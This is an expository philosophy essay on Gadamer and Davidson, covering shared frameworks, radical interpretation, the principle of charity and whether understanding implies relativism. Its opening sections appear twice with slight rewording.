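# Gadamer and Davidson on understanding and relativism: whether interpretation implies a shared framework of truths

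## What does it mean to say that understanding needs a shared framework?

The philosophers Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) and Donald Davidson (1917–2003) asked what has to be in place before one person can understand another. Gadamer worked in the German tradition of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which grew out of the reading of scripture, law and ancient literature. Davidson worked in the English-speaking analytic tradition, which has its roots in logic and the philosophy of language. Both concluded that people understand one another only against a shared background. Since the 1990s their readers have argued over what that background consists of, and whether this view makes truth depend on a person's tradition or language.

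Gadamer's central claim, set out in his main book, *Truth and Method* (1960), is that everyone comes to a text or a conversation with prejudices, by which he means judgements made before all the evidence is in. Some of these are true and some false, but a reader with none at all would have no questions to ask. Gadamer calls everything that a person can see and question from their place in history and language that person's horizon. When two speakers understand each other, or a reader understands a text, their horizons fuse into a view of the subject matter that neither had before.

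Davidson, whose strongest influence was the logician W. V. O. Quine, approached understanding through an extreme case he called radical interpretation. An interpreter with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of a speaker's mind has to work out what the speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time. Davidson thought the interpreter could start only by assuming that the speaker was, by the interpreter's own standards, largely consistent and largely right. Philosophers call this requirement the principle of charity.

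Gadamer's reader starts from the prejudices of a particular time and place, and Davidson's interpreter uses his or her own beliefs to judge who is right. This seems to make truth depend on the interpreter's standpoint, so that a reader in another century or culture may have a different truth. Yet both men also say that understanding requires a shared background. If everyone we can understand already agrees with us about a great deal, there is less room for the wholly foreign truths that a relativist imagines. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, found this tension in the relativist's favourite metaphor of different points of view. Different points of view make sense only if they can be plotted on a common system of coordinates, but such a system also makes them comparable.

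### Five things that people may share

Writers on Gadamer and Davidson use the phrase "shared framework" for at least five different things, which causes much of the difficulty. One of Davidson's examples helps to separate them. You and a friend are looking at the sea when a ketch sails by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the shorter one stands. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view, Davidson thinks it more likely that he uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch, and has made no mistake about the boat.

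Gadamer and Davidson both hold that conversation needs at least a *shared world*, as when two people look at the same boat on the same stretch of water.

You also have *shared beliefs*. You both think that the thing out there is a boat, that it floats, and that it has two masts, with the shorter one in a certain place. You could not have worked out that "yawl" was the odd word without being sure that your friend agreed with you about the rest. Davidson stresses this, arguing that we have to count other people "right in most matters" to understand them at all.

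A *shared language* is different, because it requires the two of you to mean the same things by the same words. You and he meant different things by "yawl", and you understood him anyway. Gadamer, in his writings on conversation, holds that conversation presupposes a common language or creates one, while Davidson denies that it needs one.

A *shared conceptual scheme* would be a single system of concepts with which both of you organise experience. You can share a scheme and still use different words. You and your friend both sort two-masted boats by the position of the second mast, but you label them differently. Davidson allows that speakers of different languages may have the same scheme, so long as each language translates into the other. You would have different schemes if no explanation could help you see what your friend was sorting by. Davidson thinks nobody can make sense of the claim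 that two peoples have different schemes, but he refuses to conclude that all mankind has the same one. He says that if the first claim has no clear meaning, neither does the second.

Finally, the shared framework could consist of *shared practices*, such as pointing things out to a companion, sailing, or admiring boats on a Sunday afternoon. In *Modelling Speech and Speakers*, Lazurca (2022) reads Gadamer's later work as claiming that speech rests on an agreement that consists in taking part in a common life and comes before any agreement about the meanings of words. On Lazurca's reading, Davidson requires much less. Two creatures have to react to each other and to the same things, but neither has to act as the rest of a community does.

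A person can consistently hold any of these to be necessary without holding all of them. A retired sailor who overheard you from the next bench might say that you and your friend had to see the same boat and agree about nearly everything to do with it, but did not need to use words alike or have had similar upbringings. That is close to Davidson's position. His wife might reply that you cleared up the confusion over "yawl" only because you were both speaking English and had both grown up among people who point at things and expect others to look, and that you might still go on disagreeing about boats all afternoon. This is nearer to Gadamer, although he too thinks that speakers leave a good deal about their subject undisputed. The sailor and his wife agree that a shared world is necessary but disagree about practices and language, and neither position requires an opinion about conceptual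 schemes.

Shared beliefs can also be false. Two astrologers may share a language, a set of practices and hundreds of beliefs about the planets, and much of what they agree on may be false. So even if understanding requires shared beliefs, it does not follow that it requires true ones. Davidson recognized this and offered further arguments that it does.

### Relativism, and a claim that resembles it

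The word "relativism" is at least as ambiguous. Baghramian and Carter (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* entry, classify the many views called relativist by what is held to be relative, and to what.

Relativism about truth is the view that what is true for one person or group may not be true for another, and that there is no neutral position from which to settle the matter. On this view "is true" is incomplete, like "is to the left", and "P is true" is short for "P is true for X", where X is a culture, a language or a body of belief. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described the beliefs of the Azande, a Central African people, and a relativist would say that "witchcraft causes misfortune" is true in their framework and false in that of Western science. The philosopher Harvey Siegel objects that if "true for the Azande" means only that the Azande believe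 it, nobody would dispute the statement, and the view is not relativism. If it means more, the relativist has to say what more, and Siegel doubts that anyone can.

Whether a sentence is true depends on the language it belongs to, because the same sounds could mean something else in another language. Davidson accepts this and does not think it makes truth less objective. If your friend calls a passing ketch a "yawl", and by "yawl" he means "ketch", what he said is true for everybody on the beach.

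Conceptual relativism, in the form Davidson attacked, is the view that what is true or real depends on a conceptual scheme, and that schemes can differ so much that people cannot express one in the terms of another. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher sympathetic to a milder version, asked how many objects there are on a table that holds just three things. Most people will say three. A logician who counts any combination of objects as a further object will say seven: the three single things, the three pairs, and the combination of all three. Putnam thought both answers were correct, each by its own way of using the word "object". But anyone can quickly learn both ways of counting, and each counter can explain the other's answer, so Putnam's case does not involve the failure of translation that makes conceptual relativism alarming. Davidson complained that it was hard to make the doctrine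 more intelligible "while retaining the excitement".

The weaker claim, which I will call the standpoint claim because both men accept something like it, is that justification always starts from somewhere.

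## What does it mean to say that understanding needs a shared framework?

The philosophers Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) and Donald Davidson (1917–2003) asked what makes it possible for one person to understand another. Gadamer worked in the German tradition of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which grew out of the reading of scripture, law and ancient literature. Davidson worked in the English-speaking analytic tradition, which has its roots in logic and the philosophy of language. Both concluded that people understand one another only against a shared background. Since the 1990s their readers have argued over what that background consists of, and whether this view makes truth depend on a person's tradition or language.

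Gadamer's central claim in *Truth and Method* (1960) is that we always bring prejudices to a text or a conversation. By prejudices he means judgements that we make before all the evidence is in. Some of them are true and some false, but a reader with none would have no questions to ask. Gadamer calls everything that a person can see and question from his or her place in history and language that person's horizon. When understanding succeeds, horizons fuse, which means that two speakers, or a reader and a text, reach a view of the subject matter that neither had before.

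Davidson, who was strongly influenced by the logician W. V. O. Quine, approached understanding through an extreme case he called radical interpretation. An interpreter with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of a speaker's mind has to work out what the speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time. Davidson thought the interpreter could start only by assuming that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this requirement the principle of charity.

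Gadamer's reader starts from the prejudices of a particular time and place, and Davidson's interpreter judges who is right by his or her own standards. If so, truth seems to depend on the interpreter's position, and a reader in another century or culture may have a different truth. Yet both men also say that understanding requires a shared background. If everyone we can understand already agrees with us about a great deal, there is less room for the wholly foreign truths that a relativist imagines. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, found this tension in the relativist's favourite metaphor, that of different points of view. He argued that different points of view make sense only if there is a common system of coordinates on which to plot them, and that such a system makes them comparable.

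### Five things that people may share

Much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "shared framework", which can mean at least five different things. One of Davidson's examples helps to separate them. You and a friend see a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the shorter one stands.) Your friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, Davidson thinks it more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch and has made no mistake about the boat.

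The two of you have a *shared world*, since you are both looking at the same boat on the same water. Gadamer and Davidson both hold that conversation needs at least this.

You also have *shared beliefs*. You both think that the thing out there is a boat, that it floats, that it has two masts and that the shorter one stands in a certain place. You could not have worked out that "yawl" was the odd word if you had been unsure whether your friend agreed with you about the rest. Davidson puts great weight on this, holding that we have to count other people "right in most matters" to understand them at all.

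A *shared language* is different, because it requires the two of you to mean the same things by the same words. You and he meant different things by "yawl", but you understood him anyway. Gadamer holds that a conversation presupposes or creates a common language, while Davidson denies that it needs one.

A *shared conceptual scheme* would be a single system of concepts with which you and your friend both organise experience. You can share one even if you use different words. You and your friend both sort two-masted boats by the position of the second mast and differ only in the labels you use, and Davidson allows that speakers of different languages may have the same scheme if each language can be translated into the other. You would have different schemes if no explanation, however long, could show you what your friend was sorting by. Davidson thinks nobody can make sense of the claim that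 two peoples have different schemes, but he also refuses to conclude that all mankind has the same one. If the first claim has no clear meaning, he says, neither does the second.

Finally, the shared framework may consist of *shared practices*, such as pointing things out to a companion, sailing, or admiring boats on a Sunday afternoon. Lazurca (2022), in *Modelling Speech and Speakers*, reads Gadamer as claiming that speech rests on an agreement that consists in taking part in a common life and comes before any agreement about the meanings of words. On Lazurca's reading, Davidson requires much less. Two creatures must react to each other and to the same things, but neither has to do what the rest of a community does.

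Someone can think that some of these are necessary and others are not. Suppose a retired sailor on the next bench has overheard you and your friend. He might say that the two of you had to see the same boat and agree about nearly everything to do with it, but did not need to use words alike or have similar upbringings. That is close to Davidson's position. His wife might reply that you sorted out the confusion over "yawl" only because you both spoke English and had both grown up among people who point at things and expect others to look. She could add that you might still go on disagreeing about boats all afternoon. This is closer to Gadamer's position, although he too thinks that speakers leave much about their subject undisputed. The sailor and his wife agree that a shared world is necessary but disagree about whether shared practices and a shared language are, and they can do so without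 taking a view on conceptual schemes.

Shared beliefs can also be false. Two astrologers may share a language, a set of practices and hundreds of beliefs about the planets, and much of what they agree on may be false. So an argument that understanding requires shared beliefs does not establish that it requires true ones. Davidson offered further arguments for the second claim.

### Relativism, and a claim that resembles it

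The word "relativism" is at least as ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* entry, Baghramian and Carter (2025) classify the many views that go by that name according to what is claimed to be relative, and to what.

Relativism about truth is the view that what is true for one person or group may not be true for another, and that there is no neutral position from which to settle the matter. On this view "is true" is incomplete in the way "is to the left" is, so "P is true" is short for "P is true for X", where X is a culture, a language or a body of belief. A common example is the Azande, a Central African people whose beliefs the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described. The relativist says that "witchcraft causes misfortune" is true in the Azande framework and false in that of Western science. The philosopher Harvey Siegel questions what such statements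 mean. If "true for the Azande" means only that the Azande believe it, the statement is uncontroversial and does not amount to relativism. If it means more, the relativist has to say what, and Siegel doubts that anyone can.

Whether a sentence is true depends on the language it belongs to, because the same sounds could mean something else in another language. Davidson accepts this but does not think it makes truth any less objective. If your friend uses "yawl" to mean "ketch" and calls a passing ketch a yawl, what he says is true, and it is true for everybody.

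Conceptual relativism, in the form that Davidson attacked, is the view that what is true or real depends on a conceptual scheme, and that schemes can differ so much that people cannot express one in the terms of another. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who held a milder version, asked how many objects there are on a table that holds just three things, A, B and C. Most people will say three. A logician who counts any combination of objects as a further object will say seven: the three single things, the three pairs, and the combination of all three. Putnam thought both answers were correct, because each uses the word "object" differently. But anyone can easily learn both ways of counting, and each counter can explain the other's answer. Putnam's case therefore lacks the failure of translation that makes conceptual relativism alarming. Davidson complained that it was hard to make the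 doctrine more intelligible "while retaining the excitement".

Both relativisms are stronger than the claim that justification always starts from some standpoint. Anyone who gives reasons for a belief already has other beliefs, concepts and questions, which come from a particular upbringing, language and time. Gadamer's account of prejudice is a version of this weaker claim, and Davidson's interpreter also begins from his or her own opinions.

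This does not entail relativism about truth, because a person can have good reasons for a false belief. Suppose your friend really did take the boat for a yawl because the harbourmaster's list wrongly described it as one. The list justified his belief but had no effect on where the mast was. The philosopher of language Crispin Wright distinguishes making a judgement in the light of certain standards from judging that those standards require it. He drew this distinction to defend epistemic relativists, who think that justification itself is relative to a framework, against a bad description of their view, but it helps here too. When you call the boat a ketch, you rely on standards you learned, but you are talking about the boat.

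The claim about standpoints also does not entail conceptual relativism. It would still hold if there had only ever been one culture and one language, so it cannot by itself imply that there are several conceptual schemes, let alone schemes that nobody can translate. A person who starts from one language can still learn another.

People who argue from standpoints to relativism usually rely on a further premise. One such premise is that truth is only what a community's methods of justification support. Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who admired both Gadamer and Davidson, came close to saying this, although he rejected the label "relativist" and called his view "ethnocentrism". Another is that nobody can learn from inside a standpoint that it is mistaken. Gadamer denied this, as does John McDowell, a philosopher who has drawn on him. Panda, in *Gadamer, McDowell, and the Phenomenology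 of Understanding*, quotes McDowell's remark that our worldview includes a "receptiveness to the possibility of correction", partly through what we come to appreciate in the worldviews of others.

### How the comparison arose

By coincidence, Gadamer and Davidson each wrote his first long work on the *Philebus*, a late dialogue in which Plato asks whether pleasure or intelligence makes a human life good. Marburg accepted Gadamer's study in 1928 as his Habilitation, the thesis that qualifies a German scholar to teach at a university, and he published it as *Plato's Dialectical Ethics* in 1931. Davidson's Harvard dissertation followed in 1949. Ferber (2010), in *The Origins of Objectivity in Communal Discussion*, points out that Davidson called Gadamer's study "an important book" in the dissertation, although he could read hardly any German. Ferber suspects that the classicist Werner Jaeger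 had pointed him to it. Gadamer had visited Jaeger in Berlin in 1928, and Jaeger, after moving to Harvard, had Davidson to dinner once a week.

For decades little came of this. Davidson praised Gadamer's commentary again in 1985, but Gadamer, on Ferber's account, took notice of Davidson only late in life. Davidson then contributed *Gadamer and Plato's Philebus* to *The Philosophy of Hans-Georg Gadamer* (1997), a volume in the Library of Living Philosophers, a series in which critics write about a philosopher who replies to each of them. The essay also appears in a 2005 collection of Davidson's work. Davidson was surprised that he and Gadamer had arrived in the same "intellectual neighborhood", and Gadamer replied that both of them increasingly took philosophy to mean what they found in Plato. In the same volume, David Hoy used some of Davidson's arguments to defend Gadamer against his critics.

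Kristin Gjesdal disputes the view that Gadamer and Davidson were philosophically close. In a chapter of Machamer and Wolters's collection *Interpretation*, she argues that Davidson misread Gadamer's 1931 book as an inquiry into how objective thought is possible. On her reading, Gadamer, still strongly influenced by Heidegger, was responding to a crisis in the humanities and wanted to recover philosophy as a form of self-understanding. She is persuasive about Gadamer's motives, but in her own summary of the book, two speakers direct themselves at a common subject matter. Davidson later made a very similar structure the basis of thought and speech, and the similarity does not depend on why either man arrived at it.

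John McDowell drew on Gadamer at the end of *Mind and World* (1994), and in a 1996 review Michael Friedman charged that this led to relativism. McDowell replied in "Gadamer and Davidson on Understanding and Relativism", published in *Gadamer's Century* (2002), a collection of essays for Gadamer's hundredth birthday. His essay and two others in the collection set the terms of the later debate. Jeff Malpas's "Gadamer, Davidson, and the Ground of Understanding" argues that neither philosopher rests understanding on a single foundation such as history or spirit, and that both find its ground in the interplay between speakers and their world. Charles Taylor's "Understanding the Other" sides with Gadamer and contends that anyone who tries to understand a distant culture still has a use for the idea of conceptual schemes, which Davidson wanted to abandon.

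## How does Davidson's radical interpreter learn what a stranger means?

Davidson's account rests on a thought experiment that he adapted from Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language without a dictionary or bilingual guide. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry, the linguist reasons that in his place she would say "Lo, a rabbit", and she tentatively pairs the two sentences. In this way she builds a translation manual, which matches sentences of the foreign language with sentences of her own. Quine called the exercise radical translation.

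Davidson kept Quine's linguist and stranger but replaced the translation manual with a theory of truth for the stranger's language, a finite set of rules from which the interpreter can work out the conditions under which any given sentence of that language is true. He wanted her to connect the stranger's sentences with the world, whereas a translation manual connects words only with other words. The philosopher Piers Rawling points out that you might know that a French sentence translates a German one without understanding either. Quine's linguist can understand the stranger's sentences through her manual only because she already understands English, and the manual doesn't explain how she understands English.

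Davidson also changed what counts as evidence. Quine matched sentences with patterns of stimulation at the speaker's sense organs, while Davidson matched them with things that speaker and interpreter can both see, such as rabbits, rain and boats. Quine liked to use assent and dissent because they suggested a behaviourist test. Davidson answers "I despair of behaviourism", in a passage that Tim Thornton quotes in *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist*, and lets the interpreter rely on the attitude of holding a sentence true.

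Thornton calls Davidson's method "reconstructive epistemology", because its purpose is to show what could justify our claims about what other people mean, however we arrived at them. Davidson was not describing how people actually learn a language. Field linguists may guess that a new language is related to one they know, and most of us assume that our neighbours speak as we do. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, divides the project into two questions. What knowledge would be enough to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without taking the idea of meaning for granted?

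### What the interpreter wants to know

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) begins with a man called Kurt, who says "Es regnet". The interpreter understands him if she knows, among much else, this:

> (T) "Es regnet" is true when spoken by x at t if and only if it is raining near x at t.

Davidson calls this a T-sentence. It mentions a German sentence on the left and uses English on the right to describe the weather. The letters x and t stand for a speaker and a time, which the interpreter needs because Kurt can say the same words truly at noon and falsely at one o'clock. In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) treated other sentences whose truth depends on the occasion in the same way. "That book was stolen" is true when spoken if and only if someone had already stolen the book the speaker is pointing to.

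The interpreter cannot simply list the T-sentences of German, because there is no end to the sentences. Yet German speakers, whose memories are finite, understand sentences they have never heard before. Davidson concluded that a theory of what they know must show how the meanings of sentences depend on the words in them. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with a miniature theory for French. A similar one for German talk about the weather might have four rules:

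1. "Es regnet" is true for x at t if and only if it is raining near x at t.
2. "Es schneit" is true for x at t if and only if it is snowing near x at t.
3. Adding "nicht" to either of these makes a sentence that is true for x at t if and only if the original is not.
4. Joining two sentences with "und" makes a sentence that is true for x at t if and only if both of them are.

Suppose Kurt says at noon, "Es regnet und es schneit nicht". By rule 4, he speaks truly if and only if "Es regnet" and "Es schneit nicht" are both true for him at noon. By rule 3, "Es schneit nicht" is true if and only if "Es schneit" is not. Rules 1 and 2 state when "Es regnet" and "Es schneit" are true, so the interpreter can conclude that Kurt has spoken truly if and only if it is raining and not snowing near him. She can do this even if she has never heard the sentence before. Since "und" can join any two sentences,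 including long ones that already contain it, the four rules cover infinitely many sentences.

Davidson took this form of theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had devised it for the artificial languages of logic. Tarski required the right-hand side of each T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left. Davidson could not require this, because an interpreter who already knew which sentences translated which would have nothing left to find out. He instead took truth for granted and used it to explain meaning, whereas Tarski had assumed translation in order to define truth. At first Davidson required only that the T-sentences be true.

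Truth alone is a weak test of an interpretation. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, since snow is white and grass is green, but it does not give the meaning of the German sentence. Davidson answered that no workable set of rules would produce it. Rules that linked "weiss" with green things would also make "Das ist weiss" true of lawns, and the interpreter would soon notice that Kurt, a German speaker, says it of snow.

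This solves the problem about grass, but in 1976 John Foster and Brian Loar raised a harder version, which Ludwig explains. Suppose we change rule 1 for Kurt's weather talk so that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining near x at t and 2 + 2 = 4. The arithmetic is always true, so the new rule fits every observation that the old one fits, yet Kurt was not talking about arithmetic. Davidson later held that T-sentences have to be laws, which hold for what speakers would say as well as for what they have said. Ludwig thinks this is not enough, and he seems to be right, since two and two would still make four in any situation that Kurt might meet. An interpreter would reject the new rule as needlessly complicated, and Davidson lists simplicity among the things that guide her, but it is hard to see why the simplest theory must also give Kurt's meaning. On Ludwig's own account, knowing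 the rules is not enough for understanding Kurt. The interpreter also has to know that each rule uses an English expression that means the same as the German one, and her evidence has to be able to show this.

### From what Kurt accepts to what he means

The interpreter begins by finding out which sentences Kurt holds true, and when. She can tell from what he sincerely says and from whether he agrees with sentences she tries out on him. Davidson starts here because she can know that Kurt accepts "Es regnet" without knowing that it concerns the weather. She can therefore learn this fact about his mind before she knows what he means or believes.

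She then notes what is going on around him. On a wet Saturday she can record an observation, which Davidson labels E:

> (E) Kurt is a German speaker, he holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near him on Saturday at noon.

One Saturday proves little, since church bells may also have been ringing at noon. So she watches other speakers on other days, including dry ones. If the bells turn out to make no difference and the rain does, she can generalise:

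> (GE) If x is a German speaker, then at any time t, x holds "Es regnet" true at t if and only if it is raining near x at t.

The interpreter can run the same procedure on Kurt alone, so she does not need to know beforehand that he is a "German speaker." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's more careful statements take the target of interpretation to be one person's speech over a period of time.

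(GE) is the interpreter's evidence for the T-sentence (T). Their right-hand sides are the same, but the important difference is that (T) has "is true" where (GE) has "holds true", so (GE) describes when German speakers accept the sentence and (T) describes when it is true. She can infer (T) from (GE) only if German speakers are generally right about whether it is raining near them. They need not be right every time, and Davidson expects generalisations like (GE) to have exceptions, such as when Kurt sleeps through a shower or mistakes the neighbour's lawn sprinkler for rain.

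Next she looks for logical structure. If her notes show that Kurt holds "Es regnet nicht" true roughly when he rejects "Es regnet", and that he treats "Es schneit nicht" and "Es schneit" likewise, she will conclude that "nicht" expresses negation. Similarly, if he accepts two sentences joined by "und" only when he accepts each of them, "und" probably means "and". This takes her from T-sentences for whole sentences to rules for the words in them, like the four rules above. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the search for logical structure among the interpreter's first steps, whereas Ludwig has her collect some T-sentences before she frames any rules. The order matters little because she can revise any of these results later.

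She does this by using the rules to predict what Kurt will accept, and seeing where they fail. If Kurt rejects "Es regnet" in a light drizzle and says "Es nieselt" instead, she can keep her T-sentence and decide that he failed to notice the drizzle. But if he is standing in it with his collar up, she will do better to revise her T-sentence, so that "Es regnet" requires something heavier, and add another for "Es nieselt". In the sprinkler case, she has good reason to leave the meaning alone and treat what Kurt said as a mistake, because he takes it back when he goes outside and sees the sprinkler. This is better than deciding that "Es regnet" means that water is hitting the window. Thornton points out that even her original observations are open to revision. If Kurt turns out to have been rehearsing a play on Saturday, he did not hold "Es regnet" true at all. In the end, the evidence supports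 or undermines the theory as a whole.

### One observation and two unknowns

The drizzle and sprinkler examples show that when Kurt's words don't fit the facts as the interpreter sees them, she can always say that he means something else or that he believes something false. Davidson thinks she has this choice because whether a person holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" on Saturday because of what it means and because he believes that it is raining. Davidson calls holding true "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief. At the start the interpreter knows neither, but if she knew what Kurt meant, she could read off his belief, and if she knew his belief, she could probably work out what he meant.

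The same choice arises between people who think they speak the same language, as with the friend who called a passing ketch a yawl. On a yawl the shorter mast stands behind the rudder post, and on a ketch it stands in front of it. You can interpret your friend's remark in either of these ways:

| | Ordinary meaning, false belief | Unusual meaning, true belief |
|---|---|---|
| What he means by "yawl" | a yawl | a ketch |
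| What he takes the boat to be | a yawl | a ketch |
| Where he thinks the shorter mast stands | behind the rudder post | in front of the rudder post |
| Whether he has spoken truly | no | yes |
| What you have to explain | how he misjudged the boat | how he came to use the word in this way |

Both columns account for the remark equally well. To decide between them you need to know more about your friend, and the last row of the table suggests what to look for. A misjudgement is easy to explain if the boat is half a mile off in haze, but harder to explain at close range. Suppose you point out the position of the mast, and he agrees about it but still calls the boat a yawl. You could insist that he means what you mean by "yawl", but you would have to add that he does not know how yawls differ from ketches, or that he is not listening. Davidson says we settle such cases "in order to preserve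 a reasonable theory of belief", and that we do it all the time without noticing.

The table could have many more columns. Your friend might mean "lighthouse" by "yawl" and believe that a lighthouse is sailing past. This reading is absurd, but it fits his remark as well as the other two. You can give his word any meaning if you also give him a belief to match. So a record of what people hold true, no matter how long, rules out no meaning until the interpreter limits what they may believe. Davidson's principle of charity sets that limit.

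### What charity allows the interpreter to do

The interpreter starts with two unknowns, what the speaker believes and what his words mean. She cannot work out one without the other, just as you cannot find x in x + y = 10 without a value for y. The principle of charity lets her provisionally assume what he believes and work out what he means from that. In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson already asked her to look for agreement with the speaker and to find him consistent with himself, and he later gave the two requirements separate names.

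Under the principle of *coherence*, she assumes that the speaker's thoughts are largely consistent and that he reasons more or less as logic requires. This lets her read "nicht" as "not". Without it, she could just as well read "nicht" as "indeed" and conclude that Kurt accepts "It is indeed raining" whenever he rejects "It is raining". She would find no reason to doubt that reading in her notes about what he accepts and rejects, except that it makes him contradict himself constantly.

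Under the principle of *correspondence*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place, and that his beliefs about them are, in her view, largely true. She may then move from (GE) to (T) by treating the conditions under which Kurt holds a sentence true, so far as she can discover them, as the conditions under which it is true.

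Neither part allows her to assume that any particular belief of Kurt's is true. She can still find that he was wrong about the sprinkler, but she may not start by supposing that he is wrong about most things. Correspondence applies mainly to sentences about what both of them can see. When Kurt tells her that his grandfather was the best carpenter in Bavaria, she has much more freedom to disagree, because there are many ways he might reasonably have come to believe something she thinks false.

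In 1967 Davidson wrote that the interpreter must "maximize agreement", but in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* he preferred to say that she "optimizes agreement", which leaves room for errors that she can explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, talk of maximising agreement is misleading. An interpreter who knows that Kurt grew up with weather folklore should take him to believe it, even if the two of them then agree about less. Davidson's readers disagree about whether charity still commits them to sharing most of their beliefs.

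### Why charity is not a kindness

The name "charity" is unfortunate because in ordinary life charity means giving somebody the benefit of the doubt, which we can refuse to do, as most of us do with a politician we distrust. Davidson insists that the interpreter cannot refuse, because charity is "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory".

If the interpreter assumed that Kurt is usually wrong about the weather, she would have nothing to write on the right-hand side of a T-sentence, because there are countless ways of being wrong. When it rains on Saturday, he may believe that it is snowing or that the sun is out. But if he is right about whether it is raining, he can only believe that it is raining.

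She might try a more definite uncharitable theory, on which Kurt always believes the opposite of the truth about rain and "Es regnet" means that it is dry. This theory fits (GE) perfectly, but it makes his use of an umbrella hard to explain. If he opens it whenever he believes that it is dry, she has to attribute a strange desire to him, and then a strange view of what umbrellas are for. She can keep adding such attitudes, but the more she adds, the less reason she has to say that he has beliefs about rain at all, since nothing he does connects them with wet weather. Davidson makes the related point that until the interpreter has systematically matched the speaker's sentences with her own, "there are no mistakes to make". She can find Kurt mistaken about the sprinkler only because she already knows what he means by "Es regnet".

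Charity is more than a rule of thumb for the same reason. Experience can show that a rule of thumb is unreliable, as when a birdwatcher who assumes that every large brown bird is a buzzard eventually sees an eagle. An interpreter could not discover in this way that strangers are mostly inconsistent and mostly wrong, because she would have to use charity to interpret them first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interpreter who cannot find enough consistency in a creature's behaviour has found nothing to interpret, rather than an irrational speaker.

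This is a strong argument about interpreters, but Davidson also concluded that being largely rational and largely right about one's surroundings is part of what it is to have a language. For this he needed a further premise, that what a fully informed interpreter could discover about a speaker's meaning is "all there is to learn". If Kurt could mean something definite that nobody could ever find out, however long they watched him, then charity might be the only way to interpret him and still give the wrong result.

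Davidson took his reason for the premise from Quine. People learn to speak from what they can observe of one another, and they speak so that others will understand them, so it would be odd if what they meant were hidden from every possible observer. That seems plausible for words like "rain". But Ludwig sees a serious difficulty, because Davidson also accepted that several incompatible theories of a speaker could fit all the interpreter's evidence. One natural response is that this evidence must leave some facts about meaning unsettled. If so, Davidson can no longer defend charity as a truth about all speakers by pointing out that interpreters need it.

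## Must an interpreter share most of a speaker's beliefs?

Davidson's interpreter cannot understand Kurt unless she assumes that he is largely right. Davidson concluded from this that two people can disagree about one thing only if they agree about a great many others. He developed the argument in papers published between 1973 and 1977.

1. A belief has the content it has because of its connections with other beliefs (*Thought and Talk*, 1975).
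2. To be wrong about a thing, a person must therefore be right about much else that bears on it (*Thought and Talk*).
3. The more error we attribute to someone, the less reason we have to say what the errors are about (*Thought and Talk*).
4. An interpreter has only her own view of the world to judge by, so she has to interpret a speaker as largely agreeing with her (*Radical Interpretation*, 1973, and *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, 1973).
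5. A speaker whom we can interpret must therefore be largely right, and massive error is unintelligible (*The Method of Truth in Metaphysics*, 1977).

Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, illustrates the first three steps with an example. Suppose a man says "There is milk in the fridge", and you look and find none. You conclude that he was wrong about the milk because you assume he believes that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold, and that it matters whether milk stays cold. But suppose he thinks that the fridge is warm, that people hang their coats in it, and that milk is a kind of wool. Then you have little reason to say that he has a false belief about milk. He is probably using "milk" to mean scarves and "fridge" to mean the wardrobe instead.

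This shows that beliefs come in groups, but it does less to show that the beliefs in a group have to be true. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, yet we understand their beliefs about it, partly because the chemists were right about candles, jars and scales. So Davidson can allow that a person may be wrong about a whole subject, provided they are right about enough of the ordinary things connected with it.

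Davidson sometimes required more shared belief. In *Thought and Talk* he wondered whether the ancients who called the earth flat were really thinking about this earth, since they did not know that it was a large, cool body circling a star. Siantonas objects that it was reasonable to think the earth flat before anyone had good evidence against it, such as travellers' reports of different stars in distant places. He adds that Aristotle named opponents who held this view, and that it is more charitable to Aristotle to suppose he was arguing against real opponents. The objection succeeds, but Davidson's argument does not depend on the example. People who thought the earth flat still believed that it lay under their feet, that crops grew in it, and that it was bigger than Greece. These beliefs are enough to identify what they were wrong about.

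### Agreement, truth and what people believed before they met

Readers often confuse three conclusions: that interpreter and speaker agree, that both are mostly right, and that they shared their beliefs before they met.

The argument gives good reason to think that the speaker and interpreter agree. Davidson did not expect charity to remove differences of opinion, and wrote that its purpose was to "make meaningful disagreement possible". But the interpreter doesn't have to share every belief. Kurt has thousands that she has never considered, such as those about his grandfather's workshop and the price of timber in 1950. She doesn't need to hold any of these herself, only to suppose that she would accept most of them if she knew the facts.

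She can also reach agreement by changing her mind. Suppose Kurt refuses to cross a frozen lake and holds true a sentence that she translates as "The ice is thin here". She thinks the ice is thick and concludes that he is mistaken. Then she drills a hole, finds that he was right, and gives up her belief.

For the same reason, the argument does not show that the two shared their beliefs beforehand. A Norwegian fisherman and a camel herder from the Sahara may each be right about nearly everything around him and still have few particular beliefs in common. If they meet in a railway station, each can see what the other sees, and they will agree about the trains and the benches. Davidson's argument implies that each man arrived with a large stock of mostly true beliefs, but not that they arrived with the same stock or got it from a common tradition. Gadamer, however, thinks that conversation presupposes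 an agreement of another kind.

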